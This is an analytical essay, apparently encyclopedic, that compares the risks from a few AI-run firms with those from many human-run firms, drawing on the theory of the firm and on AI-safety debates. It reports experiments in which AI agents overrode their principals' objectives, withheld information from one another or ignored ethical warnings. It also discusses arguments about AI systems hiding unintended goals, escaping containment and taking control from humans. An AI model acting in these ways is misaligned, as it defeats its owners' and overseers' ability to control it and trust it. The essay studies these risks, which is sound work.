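# Risks from a few AI-run firms and from many human-run firms compared

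## What is being compared

AI governance is the study of how rules and institutions shape the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). One question in the field is whether companies run by AI would be more dangerous than companies run by people. One version of this question compares the risk of serious harm in two economies. In the first, many firms with human staff and managers do the work. In the second, a few firms do it, and fast AI systems make most of their decisions.

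In a human-run firm, the managers and most of the staff are people, whatever software they use. In an automated firm, AI systems make most of the decisions and do most of the work, though people may own the firm. Most of these systems are AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps by taking actions such as placing an order or sending an invoice. Many different agents can run on one base model, an AI model that a developer trains once and many products share.

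### The firm as an agent

The economist Ronald Coase gave the classic account of what makes something a firm in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). Outside firms, prices direct production through a series of exchanges, while inside a firm a person in charge directs it. For example, a worker moves from one department to another because someone orders it, not because relative prices have changed. On this account, firms exist because using the market has costs, including finding out prices and negotiating a separate contract for each exchange. An employment contract replaces many such contracts with one, in which the worker agrees to follow directions within certain limits. Coase had human entrepreneurs in mind, but the definition still works if software gives the orders.

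People also talk about firms as if they had aims of their own, and there is a respectable case for doing so. According to the philosopher Christian List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, an agent has states that represent how things are (its beliefs), states that encode how it would like things to be (its goals), and a capacity to act on its goals in light of its beliefs. A supermarket chain plausibly meets all three conditions, with its sales records, its profit targets and its power to change prices. List argues that social scientists cannot explain what firms do without treating them as goal-directed, and that this gives a provisional reason to think they are. List also suggests that a profit-maximising firm fits the economist's picture of a rational, self-interested actor better than any human does.

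The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling thought this way of talking seriously misleading. "The firm is not an individual," they wrote in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). They saw it as a legal fiction that connects contracts among owners, workers, lenders, suppliers and customers, whose conflicting aims settle into some sort of balance. A firm's behaviour is then like that of a market, which people don't describe as wanting anything. List grants that members of a firm may disagree or even fight for control, but holds that the firm still counts as an agent so long as observers need the idea to explain its overall behaviour. Both views can be useful. Assuming that a firm wants profit helps predict its prices and output fairly well. It is much less helpful for predicting what happens when a manager tells an engineer to approve an unsafe part, and such cases matter a good deal for risk.

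The engineer's case is one form of the principal-agent problem, which is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to pursue your goals instead of their own. (The engineer's own goals may be better than the firm's.) Jensen and Meckling divided the cost of this problem into three parts. Suppose a restaurant owner hires a manager. The owner pays an accountant to check the till, which is a monitoring cost. The manager leaves a deposit against missing stock, which is a bonding cost. The manager still closes early on slow nights when the owner would have stayed open, and what the owner loses as a result is the residual loss.

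The principal-agent problem remains when the agent is an AI system. Alignment is the degree to which such a system pursues what the people responsible for it intend. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay whose author is only 25% sure that it roughly describes the future, copies of a single AI chief executive replace all middle managers. No employee then works against the firm's profits, but a sharper principal-agent problem arises between the AI, which knows everything about the business, and the shareholders, who know almost nothing. If firms came to look like this, treating a firm as one agent would be less of a simplification than it is today. But firms might instead resemble the one that the consultancy BCG pictures, which has no employees and is a network of highly specialised agents under a central one. If those agents had somewhat different goals, Jensen and Meckling's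 comparison of a firm to a market would still apply.

### Degrees of automation

Few firms would go from human-run to automated in one step. *A brief history of the automated corporation*, a fictional history written as if in 2041, describes the stages. At first, the firm is still human-run, but staff consult AI systems in their everyday work and managers rebuild workflows around the tasks that AI does well. Later, AI systems take over management, leaving a human board of directors at the top, people in the jobs that suit them, and almost nobody in between. Once cheap general-purpose robots arrive, many firms stop using human workers even for physical tasks. These firms still have human owners, and nearly every country in the story still requires a human board.

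*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), a paper on corporate law, gives one reason AI could replace managers before warehouse staff. Owners delegate to managers because managers can adapt when something unexpected happens, but that flexibility is worth less where the parameters of a decision are computable.

The opposite order is possible too. BCG describes Microsoft's idea of the "frontier firm", in which AI agents do the core work while people oversee them. A single scale of automation therefore doesn't separate who decides from who does the work. A firm can have AI managers and human packers, or human managers and AI programmers. In a fully automated firm, AI both makes the decisions and does the work.

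Some companies and governments are making plans for firms at the AI-run end of the range. *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026) reports that a startup named Skyfall AI planned to buy a small software or online-retail business for up to $1 million and let its AI run much of it. In Delaware, the Secretary of State and the head of an AI company jointly proposed a new legal form for AI agents. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) suggests trying it in a regulatory sandbox, a controlled trial under official supervision. Argentina's government has gone further and sent its Congress a bill that would allow companies with no shareholders. *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (The Next Web, 2026) notes that a human would still have to answer for such a company's debts.

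A firm can be automated even if its filings name human officers, so its legal form can be a poor guide to who is in charge. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, includes a scenario in which companies never plan to automate fully. They make one department at a time more efficient, until an automated steel manufacturer is placing hundreds of orders while its human managers are still reviewing the first batch. In *A brief history of the automated corporation*, people hold the posts that the law reserves for humans but increasingly let AI systems do most or all of the job.

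### Speed, numbers and quality

Automation could change a firm's capabilities in several ways. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms that an intellect far beyond the human level might take.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quotes Bostrom's example of a simulated human brain running at ten thousand times the speed of a biological one. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many fields, far exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

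Existing companies come closest to the collective form. AISafety.info, a website that introduces AI safety to newcomers, gives the example of a corporation that can design every part of a smartphone because the work can be split into tasks that one person can do. But no number of employees could program an operating system in one minute. Einstein invented general relativity, but ten thousand average physicists working together probably would not have.

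For firms, the difference between speed and numbers is largely the difference between latency, the time one decision takes to pass through an organisation, and throughput, the amount of work the organisation completes in a given time. Hiring people usually raises throughput but does little to reduce latency, and may well increase it. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, illustrates this with the theft of chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can step in as quickly as any individual could, but the organisation worked out the procedures and incentives that put the employee there well beforehand, perhaps over months or years. An automated firm might improve on both latency and throughput. Two firms with the same yearly output could then differ enormously in how soon they react to a rival or an inspector.

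### A thousand firms and ten

Suppose that 1,000 human-run firms produce everything in one economy, and 10 automated firms produce the same total in another. These numbers are illustrative, not a forecast. Holding output equal keeps the size of the economy from affecting the comparison. If the automated firms produced ten times as much, they might do more damage simply because they did more drilling, shipping and lending.

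These two economies differ in the number of firms and also in who runs them, which makes four cases.

| | Human-run | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 firms | Many managements, each responsible for a small share of output | Many small AI-run firms, possibly on one base model |
| 10 firms | A few giants with large human staffs | A few giants under AI management |

Ten human-run giants would not be unusual, since two companies, Boeing and Airbus, make most of the world's large airliners. A thousand automated firms could be easy to set up. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) carries the abstract of a paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, who observes that AI entities cost almost nothing to create. Their owners can therefore split a business into many entities, each with very little capital to pay for any harm it does. Zucca adds that many of them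 may run on the same model, so that one defect causes harm across all of them at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Policy can also change the number of firms. In *A brief history of the automated corporation*, regulators break up AI-run conglomerates more readily than they used to break up human-run ones, because a break-up normally loses less efficiency. Whether automation alone would reduce the number of firms is a separate question.

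Zucca's point also makes it harder to count firms. If one owner registers fifty companies and one AI system directs them all, the register shows fifty firms, but Coase's definition suggests one, since all the orders come from a single source. Coase's count is more useful for assessing risk because it tracks the number of separate decision-makers. However, it doesn't account for the chance that two firms with separate owners and managers may make the same mistake on the same day because both are built on the same base model.

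A little notation helps to keep the two variables apart. Write R(n, human) for the risk from n human-run firms and R(n, AI) for the risk from n automated ones, with total output fixed. Then:

R(10, AI) − R(1,000, human) = [R(10, human) − R(1,000, human)] + [R(10, AI) − R(10, human)]

The left-hand bracket is the effect of having fewer firms while people stay in charge, and the right-hand bracket is the effect of automating ten giant firms. One could instead automate the 1,000 firms first and then reduce their number. The effect of automation might then be larger or smaller, since automation may matter more in a giant firm than in a small one.

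Arguments about AI-run companies often mix claims about the number of firms with claims about automation. The claim that automated firms would be dangerous because each would be rich enough to pressure governments is mainly about number, since ten human-run firms with the same output would each have a tenth of the economy too. The claim that automated firms would act before any regulator could respond is about automation, and if it is true of 10 firms it could be true of 1,000. Comments from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that gathered the judgements of 272 experts, show that people can picture AI dangers involving very different numbers of actors. One anonymous comment describes the three largest private AI corporations gaining power from the data they hold and selling that data to a government for surveillance. Another describes people losing track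 of millions of autonomous AI agents.

### Sizes of harm

"Serious harm" covers events of very different sizes. Ordinary corporate harm, such as accidents, fraud and pollution, is the kind that courts, insurers and regulators already deal with, though it can be terrible for the people affected. One of List's examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a passenger ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the deaths. List's other example is the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010.

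The oil spill is also an example of an externality, a cost that a firm's activity imposes on people who have no part in its transactions. Someone who fishes in the Gulf may lose a season's catch without ever having worked for the oil company or bought from it. The ferry's passengers had bought tickets, so their deaths were not an externality in this strict sense. A firm can cause an externality without ill will. If it counts only its own revenue and costs, it will leave out the lost catch unless the law or someone's conscience makes it do otherwise.

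A catastrophe is harm on the scale of a whole country or more, such as a pandemic that kills millions or a long breakdown of the food supply, from which humanity could still recover. The line between ordinary harm and catastrophe is partly a matter of convention. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future. The line between catastrophe and existential disaster is firmer, because it depends on whether anyone is left who can change the rules afterwards.

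Which of the two economies is safer may depend on the size of the harm. In *A brief history of the automated corporation*, automated firms cause significantly less harm that ends in lawsuits than the human-run firms they replaced, but some researchers still worry about a "triggering event" that would make automated systems err en masse. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence about real firms, but the combination is coherent. Automation could bring fewer oil spills every year and also a higher chance of a disaster larger than any firm has ever caused. In that case, a person who cared mostly about ordinary harm might prefer the automated economy, while a person who agreed on all the facts but cared mostly about extinction might prefer the human-run one.

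## The view that automated firms would be no worse than the firms we have

Large companies can already do things that no individual can, and they pursue goals that few people would choose for the world as a whole, yet people have lived alongside them for centuries. Some writers on AI therefore doubt that AI-run firms would be a new kind of danger. A more cautious claim is that they might be, but that anyone who says so must explain how they would differ from existing companies.

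### Replacing "AI system" with "corporation"

The cautious claim comes from Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) begins with the usual argument that AI poses an existential risk, or "x-risk". First, superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, because it is useful to give a system an objective and let it work out the rest. Second, their goals will probably be terrible for humans, because nobody knows how to give an AI system exactly the goals its developers intend, and most goals give a system some reason to seek control of everything. Third, systems with such goals would probably take control of the future from humans. They might do this quickly, by inventing some overwhelming technology, or slowly, by accumulating money and influence.

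Grace then applies the same argument to corporations. Corporations are goal-directed, because goal-directed behaviour is profitable. Their goals differ from human goals, and nobody knows how to give a corporation precisely the goals society wants it to have. The original argument gives the example of an AI system whose only objective is to maximise a company's revenue. It might serve the company well for a time, then blatantly harm society once it had enough influence. Grace replaces this system with a corporation that maximises revenue, which is a common kind of corporation. Corporations are also far more capable than individuals, so they should gradually gain power at everyone else's expense. It seems to follow that corporations will probably take control of the future from humanity.

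Very few people believe that corporations are an existential threat. Grace accepts that the argument points to real problems with corporations, but writes that "we do not generally consider such issues existentially deadly". An argument that leads to such an implausible conclusion must be wrong or incomplete. Grace mentions three things that might be missing. Perhaps corporations are safe because they consist of people, who can rein them in to some extent. Perhaps they are not smart enough to take over, or not coherent enough, meaning that they don't pursue one consistent set of goals. Any of these explanations could be right, but then anyone making the argument about AI has to include it and show that AI systems differ from corporations in that respect.

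People who expect automated firms to be worse therefore need to identify a relevant difference between them and existing firms, but they may be able to do so. If an engineer predicts that a new bridge will collapse because it is made of steel and carries heavy lorries, the reasoning is bad, since plenty of old bridges fit that description and still stand. The new bridge might still collapse because of a cracked girder. Critics of the comparison have suggested several relevant differences between automated firms and corporations. Robert Miles's video *Why Not Just Think of AGI Like a Corporation* points to the limits on how well groups of people can pool their intelligence. Another difference follows from the definition of an automated firm. If corporations are safe because they consist of people, a firm that replaces those people loses that safeguard.

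Grace admits that a couple of pieces of the argument don't apply to corporations, but thinks they aren't essential. One of them may matter more than Grace thinks. Developers make AI systems by machine learning, which adjusts a model to fit a great many examples, and the resulting system could have goals its developers didn't intend. It might even hide them until it was free to act. Corporations don't form this way. A corporation may have bad goals, but somebody who works there usually knows what they are.

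Grace's essay also gives more direct reasons to think that automated firms could be tolerable. An AI system might behave like someone who is trying to make Walmart profitable but isn't willing to do anything at all for its profits. It would forecast demand and plan its strategy, but it wouldn't build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brain. Even a system that did try to maximise Amazon's market share, within broad legality, might never find that murdering everyone was its best strategy. The only harm might be that people buy too much from Amazon. In *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, one of the hosts contrasts telling an AI system to maximise the number of paperclips with telling it to act like a very smart chief executive of a paperclip company. Grace likes the example but points out that chief executives do sometimes think about how to maximise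 paperclips, so a good imitation of one might do the same.

Grace ends the essay by calling existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, though not an overwhelmingly likely outcome. Some of the essay's reassuring scenarios are now out of date. In one, customers mostly want systems like the GPT and DALL-E of 2022, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about in the world. Developers have since built and sold many agents.

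### Competition, liability and insurance

The economist Robin Hanson goes further than Grace. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a June 2022 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he sees no reason to worry much more about an AI system gaining control of a firm than about a group of humans doing so.

Hanson argues that if AI systems took over some of the roles in which people help and harm each other, such as employer and employee or landlord and tenant, most of the harm they did would come through those roles, and competition would limit it much as it does now. A landlord can't exploit tenants much if the tenants can move. An AI system might be smarter than its customers, but it would have equally smart rivals, and the customers would have AI advisers. Hanson also thinks something similar has already happened, because firms and governments far more intelligent than any individual took over many roles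 in the last few centuries, and people don't seem much worse off for it. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical reply, quotes his view that large organisations are in effect "super-intelligences" and that competition between them "keeps them tolerable".

The owners of an AI system might lose control of it. Hanson gives the example of a taxi firm whose AI scheduler stops sending cars to waiting passengers. The firm would soon notice and replace it. Hanson concedes that an AI system that ran the whole firm and ignored its investors would be harder to deal with, and might do substantial damage before they could cut off its resources. But human managers sometimes stage "coups" against owners too, and the usual remedies seem to work. Such a coup also mainly harms the owners. Where bystanders could get hurt, as with cars or nuclear power plants, Hanson would rely on legal liability, backed by insurance,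 to cover their losses.

This is a good answer for ordinary corporate harm. It is much weaker for catastrophes, because an insurer can pay only what it has, and it fails for extinction, which would leave nobody to compensate. It also depends on having many competitors. Marginal Revolution's *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk* (2023) quotes Hanson's forecast of "lawful capitalism", in which many organisations supply many AI systems and the best system in each area has many rivals of similar ability. Hanson expects firms to cheat their customers or pollute only rarely. In the notation of the previous section, this supports the claim that R(1,000, AI) is close to R(1,000, human). It is less reassuring about R(10, AI), since a dissatisfied customer would have only nine other firms to turn to, and perhaps only one in the same line of business.

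Hanson's reassurance rested partly on the state of AI in 2022. He estimated that AI contributed less than 5% of the economy and wrote that no recent machine learning system seemed remotely inclined to mount a coup. By August 2026, several leading developers and the UK's AI Security Institute had disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026).

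Hanson has also replied to a less dramatic worry. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano fears that AI systems will become extremely good at hitting easily measured targets, such as profit, while people gradually lose any real influence over where society is heading. At some point, he suggests, an automated corporation might "just take the money and run". In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson treats this as a principal-agent problem and says economists have found nothing like this outcome. Their models typically assume perfectly rational agents, who are in effect infinitely smart, yet the principals lose only modest amounts. He argues it is far from obvious that a twelve-year-old monarch would be better off hiring stupider people to run the kingdom. Like Grace, Hanson concludes that the burden of argument lies with those who think AI is radically different.

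But Hanson also lists factors that do make principal-agent problems worse. Two of the factors are agents being able to hide more of what they know and do, and agents being able to coordinate more easily. The firm in *What fully automated firms will look like*, run by copies of one AI chief executive, would have both problems, so its shareholders would have good reason to worry even if intelligence did no harm by itself.

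A reader's comment on the Overcoming Bias post describes a 2023 experiment by S. Phelps and R. Ranson that gave AI agents a simple online shopping task. Agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives. Those models are now old and the task was small, so the experiment shows that such conflicts can happen but not how much they would cost a firm's owners.

### Agents built to obey the law

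Automated firms might even be better than human-run ones. Managers settle many things in conversations that nobody writes down, but software can record every instruction it receives and every action it takes. After an accident, an auditor could trace the decision that caused it. The auditor could perhaps also run the same AI system again with slightly different facts to see what it would have done, which is impossible with a human manager.

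Developers might also be able to build agents that refuse to break the law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their principals and will break the law whenever this serves their principals' interests. A henchman may still obey most laws, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid attracting the police. A law-following AI is loyal too, but only within the law. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents, without necessarily giving them rights. They also want it to require the people who build or use agents to make sure the agents are law-following, at least where the stakes are high.

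AI models can already read laws in ordinary language, so an agent could follow them without anyone translating statutes into computer code. It could look up the relevant rules, reason about them and consult a lawyer in hard cases. O'Keefe and colleagues haven't settled which laws an agent must follow, though they care much more about laws against murder than laws against jaywalking. They are also unsure what an agent should do when the law is unclear. It could predict how a court would rule, but it would have to ignore the possibility of bribing the judge.

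As O'Keefe and colleagues explain, the law does more than punish companies after they do wrong. States grant charters only for lawful purposes, and courts can dissolve a company that keeps breaking the law. Directors who deliberately make a company break the law violate their duty to the company, and they must also watch for lawbreaking by others in the firm. Regulators can bar some offenders from running companies. These rules are a precedent that supports the case for law-following AI, but they also reveal a weakness in the claim that automated firms would be no worse. Many of them work by threatening people's careers and reputations. If AI agents replaced those people, the firm would be less law-abiding unless the agents had some respect for the law themselves.

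If AI agents followed the law, automated firms could be easier to police than human-run ones. The state could spend less on investigators and would have less reason to pry into people's private affairs. O'Keefe and colleagues expect law-following agents to be only "a bit more angelic than many humans".

The main difficulty is that nobody knows how to ensure that an agent follows the law. Existing alignment methods offer no strong guarantee for advanced agents, and O'Keefe and colleagues note that these methods often failed in the leading models of the time. A developer could sincerely try to train a law-following agent and end up with a lawless one. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) takes this criticism further. It accepts that the legal side of the proposal is workable, noting that Spanish law already recognises entities without legal personality, but argues that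 alignment research undermines the assumption that developers can build in lasting obedience to the law.

Better alignment wouldn't solve the whole problem either, because an agent that does exactly what its principal wants will break the law if the principal wants it to. Some principals would want that, because obeying the law makes their goals harder to achieve and an AI agent has practical advantages over a human accomplice. It wouldn't testify against its employer in return for a lighter sentence, and its memory might be erasable. Complete records could make an automated firm easy to audit, but they will exist only if somebody makes the firm keep them.

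O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that penalties after the fact would be enough. Lawbreaking by a sophisticated agent may be hard to detect, and a company can arrange to have little money to pay damages. The second point is also a problem for Hanson, who relies on liability. In some high-stakes settings, O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore test agents before deployment and allow only those that reach a minimum score. They favor this most strongly in government and are less sure about private firms, since a strict approval system could hold back innovation and restrict personal liberty. A milder rule would make developers disclose which laws their agents follow and how reliably. Another would let people cancel a contract if an AI henchman had tricked them into it.

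The proposal is at an early stage. More than forty scholars discussed it at a workshop in August 2025, and LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their ideas without trying to state a consensus. Even firms that always followed the law could do serious harm if the law allowed it, and lawmakers would probably need to write new laws for AI agents.

### The record of governments

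Hanson's and O'Keefe's safeguards both need a government that can enforce the law against firms. Grace's comparison has a problem because corporations have always had to live with more powerful organisations. The governments of the United States and China are much larger and more powerful than any company. If the most powerful AI systems are the ones to worry about, perhaps they should be compared with the most powerful human organisations.

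Governments have a worse record than firms. They have built large stockpiles of nuclear weapons and have apparently come close to using them many times. Some have seized enormous power and brought disaster on many people. If Grace's argument were about governments, its conclusion would no longer look absurd, since many people do think that nuclear-armed states put humanity's future at risk. It would then be much harder to say that the original argument proves too much.

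The record of governments doesn't prove the original argument right either, since no government has ever ruled the whole world or lasted forever. Governments are also an imperfect guide to firms. A democratic government, for instance, answers to its citizens, while a firm answers mainly to its owners.

Governments may also be part of why corporations have been fairly safe. No state would let a company keep its own nuclear arsenal, and a powerful state would probably act against any company that threatened to become its rival. If this is why corporations haven't done worse, their record is weak evidence of how they would behave if no government could restrain them. Automated firms would then be as safe as today's firms only if governments could still control them.

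Governments may also come to rely on AI agents. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025) calls for checking that agents will obey the law, even when instructed otherwise, before they are given any government power. Soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, and civil servants have some right to refuse them. A government staffed by AI agents that obeyed unlawful orders would lack this safeguard, and it could be more dangerous than the firms it was supposed to control.

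## The view that slowness and poor coordination keep human-run firms safe

Grace challenged critics to find something that keeps corporations fairly safe and that AI systems would lack. Several people have answered that firms staffed by people react slowly, can't think much better than their cleverest members, and often have members who pursue conflicting aims. If those limits have been protecting everyone else, automation could remove the protection even if it left a firm's goals unchanged.

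### Slow reactions

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, accepts much of the comparison between corporations and superintelligent AI. In *Why Not Just Think of AGI Like a Corporation*, he agrees that a corporation is more or less an agent and can beat any individual at some tasks. But firms get this advantage from the volume of work they can get through, and they are slow to complete individual tasks.

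No system can react faster than its slowest essential part, and in a human-run firm that part is usually a person. Suppose five managers must approve a proposal in turn, and each takes a day. Hiring a hundred more managers would let the firm consider many more proposals each week, but each proposal would still take five days.

Miles thinks this slowness is a big part of why corporations can be controlled, since even governments can sometimes move fast enough to deal with them. An automated firm could combine a giant corporation's throughput with reactions faster than any person's, and nobody has ever faced a general intelligence like that.

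This argument is stronger for some industries than for others. A construction firm whose AI managers decide everything in a second must still wait for concrete to set. Trading, advertising and software firms have much less to wait for.

### The best of a thousand ideas

Miles also doubts that groups of people can think much better than individuals. Specialisation broadens a firm's knowledge, because one person can understand engines while another understands aerodynamics, but it doesn't make the firm better at engines than its best engine designer. Some tasks, such as choosing a strategy, don't divide into specialities, though a firm can still ask everyone for a suggestion and keep the best one.

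In Miles's model of this, each idea has a quality score drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of ideas score between 80 and 120. If n people offer one idea each and the firm keeps the best, the expected score of that idea is

100 + 20 × m(n)

where m(n) is the expected value of the largest of n independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For 2 people, m is 0.56 and the best idea scores about 111 on average. For 100 people, m is 2.51 and the score is 150. For 1,000 people, m is 3.24 and the score is 165, so hiring ten times as many people has added only 15 points. Asking all eight billion people on Earth would raise the score to only about 228. (The averages in the video are lower, at around 135 for 1,000 people. They don't follow from a standard deviation of 20, but they show the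 same diminishing returns.)

Miles calls even this model too optimistic about corporations. It assumes that people's ideas are independent, but colleagues tend to think of similar things. It also assumes that the firm can tell which idea is best. If every pair of ideas has a correlation of ρ, the gain from asking more people is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). If the ideas are independent but the manager's ratings have a correlation of r with true quality, the gain is multiplied by r. The table shows the expected score of the chosen idea when either correlation is 0.5.

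| People | Independent ideas, perfect judgement | Similar ideas (ρ = 0.5) | Imperfect judgement (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 111 | 108 | 106 |
| 10 | 131 | 122 | 115 |
| 100 | 150 | 135 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 146 | 132 |

In this example, a thousand people with a mediocre manager do about as well as ten people with a perfect one. Good judgement is hard to obtain, because the skills needed to tell whether a rocket design will explode are close to the skills needed to design one that won't. Miles's example of an idea that people would have rejected comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game decided by its 37th move, which a commentator at first took for a mistake. A human Go team would almost certainly have rejected that move if one of its members had suggested it.

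For simplicity, Miles leaves out firms that use AI, but real human-run firms do use it. Their managers can ask an AI system for a thousand strategies, some of which no person would have thought of. Rejecting the ones they don't understand keeps the human limit in place, but if managers routinely accept them on trust, the AI system is making the decisions, even though the managers are formally in charge.

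Automation doesn't remove every limit in the model either. Copies of one AI system may have very similar ideas. If the correlation between their ideas were 0.9, the best idea from 1,000 copies would score about 120 on average, slightly worse than the best from five independent people. To do much better, an AI system would need a higher average. If its typical idea scored 200, that idea would match the best from about two million people.

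### Too few people and too little agreement

The alignment researchers Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein replied to Grace in 2022. They worry more about AI than about corporations because a corporation has no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity. One reason is that it employs relatively few people. The largest private employers have about two million staff, roughly one in four thousand people worldwide. A corporation might still be dangerous if its members coordinated extremely well, but they share only some of its goals, and poor coordination wastes a lot of their effort.

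Jenner and Treutlein don't think AI has a similar ceiling. Grace asked whether a system somewhat more capable than one person could take over the world, but Jenner and Treutlein expect developers to go well past that level, partly because rivals keep making each other's tasks harder. For example, an AI system that places political advertisements might be good enough to win an election, but if the other party gets one too, winning requires a system that can beat it. They think AI systems will eventually become capable enough to disempower humanity.

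The point about staff numbers fits today's economy better than one made up of ten human-run giants. The world has more than three billion workers. If ten firms employed them all, each would have over 300 million staff, nearly the population of the United States. Such a firm would be large enough to threaten almost anyone, so the case for its safety would rest mostly on its staff coordinating poorly.

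### Staff who are copies of one another

AI staff might coordinate much better than human staff. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes this case in *What fully automated firms will look like*, arguing that people focus too much on how clever one AI system will be and too little on what many of them could do together.

The simplest advantage is that AI workers can be copied. A firm with one outstanding AI engineer can have a million of them if it can afford the computing power, and because all the copies share the cost of training, it can afford to train them in great depth. It can also copy whole teams, including the combinations of skills that make them work well. A human-run firm can't do this with its best people, who take decades to train and can each be in only one place at a time.

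Patel also expects AI staff to pool what they learn. The head of Google can't follow every product launch and customer conversation, and depends on filtered reports. An AI chief executive could create specialised copies of itself, send them out to work, and absorb what they had learned. Some would be distilled copies, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one and are cheaper to run. The copies might not need words, because they could pass each other the internal numerical states in which a model represents information. Patel expects this to end nearly all miscommunication, but suggests in a footnote that firms might keep something like words, since having to put a thought briefly forces the speaker to work out what matters.

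A successful automated firm could also copy itself, reproducing its culture exactly. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why the best corporations haven't cloned themselves and taken over every market. Branwen answers that corporations consist of people, who aren't interchangeable, so a corporation can't reliably reproduce its own culture even from one decade to the next.

In experiments, however, copies of the same model have sometimes cooperated poorly. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, gave ten copies of the same model different pieces of information and a series of tasks that required pieces held by the others. Copies lost nothing by sharing, and the instructions told every copy to maximise the group's revenue. A simple policy of always asking, always sharing and submitting finished work at once resulted in 204 completed tasks in 20 rounds.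 Copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% of that number, copies of OpenAI's o3 only 17%, and copies of the weaker o3-mini 50%.

To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. The o3 group rose to 95% of the ideal when software answered every request truthfully, but reached only 15% when software made the requests and the copies had to answer them. So the o3 copies could request and use information, but often didn't pass it on. A small payment for sharing helped models with this problem. General capability didn't predict performance, though the study tested only eight models, too few to rule out a connection.

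Copies can also fail when they are trying to help. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model half the facts each, let them talk, and compared their score with that of a single copy that had all the facts. The weakest of the 11 models lost about half their success when the facts were split. Typically, one copy stated something neither had been told, or failed to ask for a missing fact, and the other accepted the answer without checking it. Telling the copies to avoid these mistakes recovered about 38% of the loss.

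Coding agents have similar trouble. *CooperBench* (2026) describes agents that broke promises to each other or left questions unanswered. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), agents built on Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 often failed to coordinate in environments so simple that they should almost never have failed.

None of these experiments tested the kind of firm that Patel describes. Their agents exchanged messages and couldn't merge what they had learned, and developers have since released stronger models. The experiments do show that copies of an agent don't automatically act as a single mind.

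Large teams of agents can still achieve a great deal. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that the agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. If all 10,000 worked throughout, that is 880,000 hours of work, or about 440 years for someone who works 2,000 hours a year. Mathematics suits this approach unusually well because a proof can be checked mechanically, while a firm's choice of which rival to buy cannot. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so nobody had to recognise a good idea by eye.

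### When poor coordination does harm

Poor coordination may make it harder for a firm to seize power, but it can make ordinary accidents more likely. After the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized and passengers died, an inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that ran it.

AI teams can have the same problem. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with teams on 12 business tasks. They based ten on cases in which US federal agencies had accused companies of breaking the law. In one, a regional bank wanted to raise its profits, which a real lender had done by discriminating against some borrowers. Teams built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 wrote proposals that scored higher than a single agent's for business value but lower for ethics.

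The division of labour was part of the explanation. An agent assigned to make financial projections didn't think about who might get hurt, whereas an agent working alone could see the whole problem. Some team members did raise ethical concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them. A human-run firm can fail in the same way when an engineer's warning never reaches anyone who would act on it.

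This weakness doesn't seem permanent. When Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between teams and single agents nearly disappeared in the consultancy tasks and in a task about treating hospital patients, but it was as large as before in one about recommending news articles. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap, although one of them scored poorly on ethics both alone and in a team.

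Better coordination could therefore make an automated firm safer in its everyday business but more dangerous if its goals were bad. A well-coordinated team would pass on the engineer's warning, but it would also be better at carrying out a plan to deceive the firm's owners.

### Merging goals

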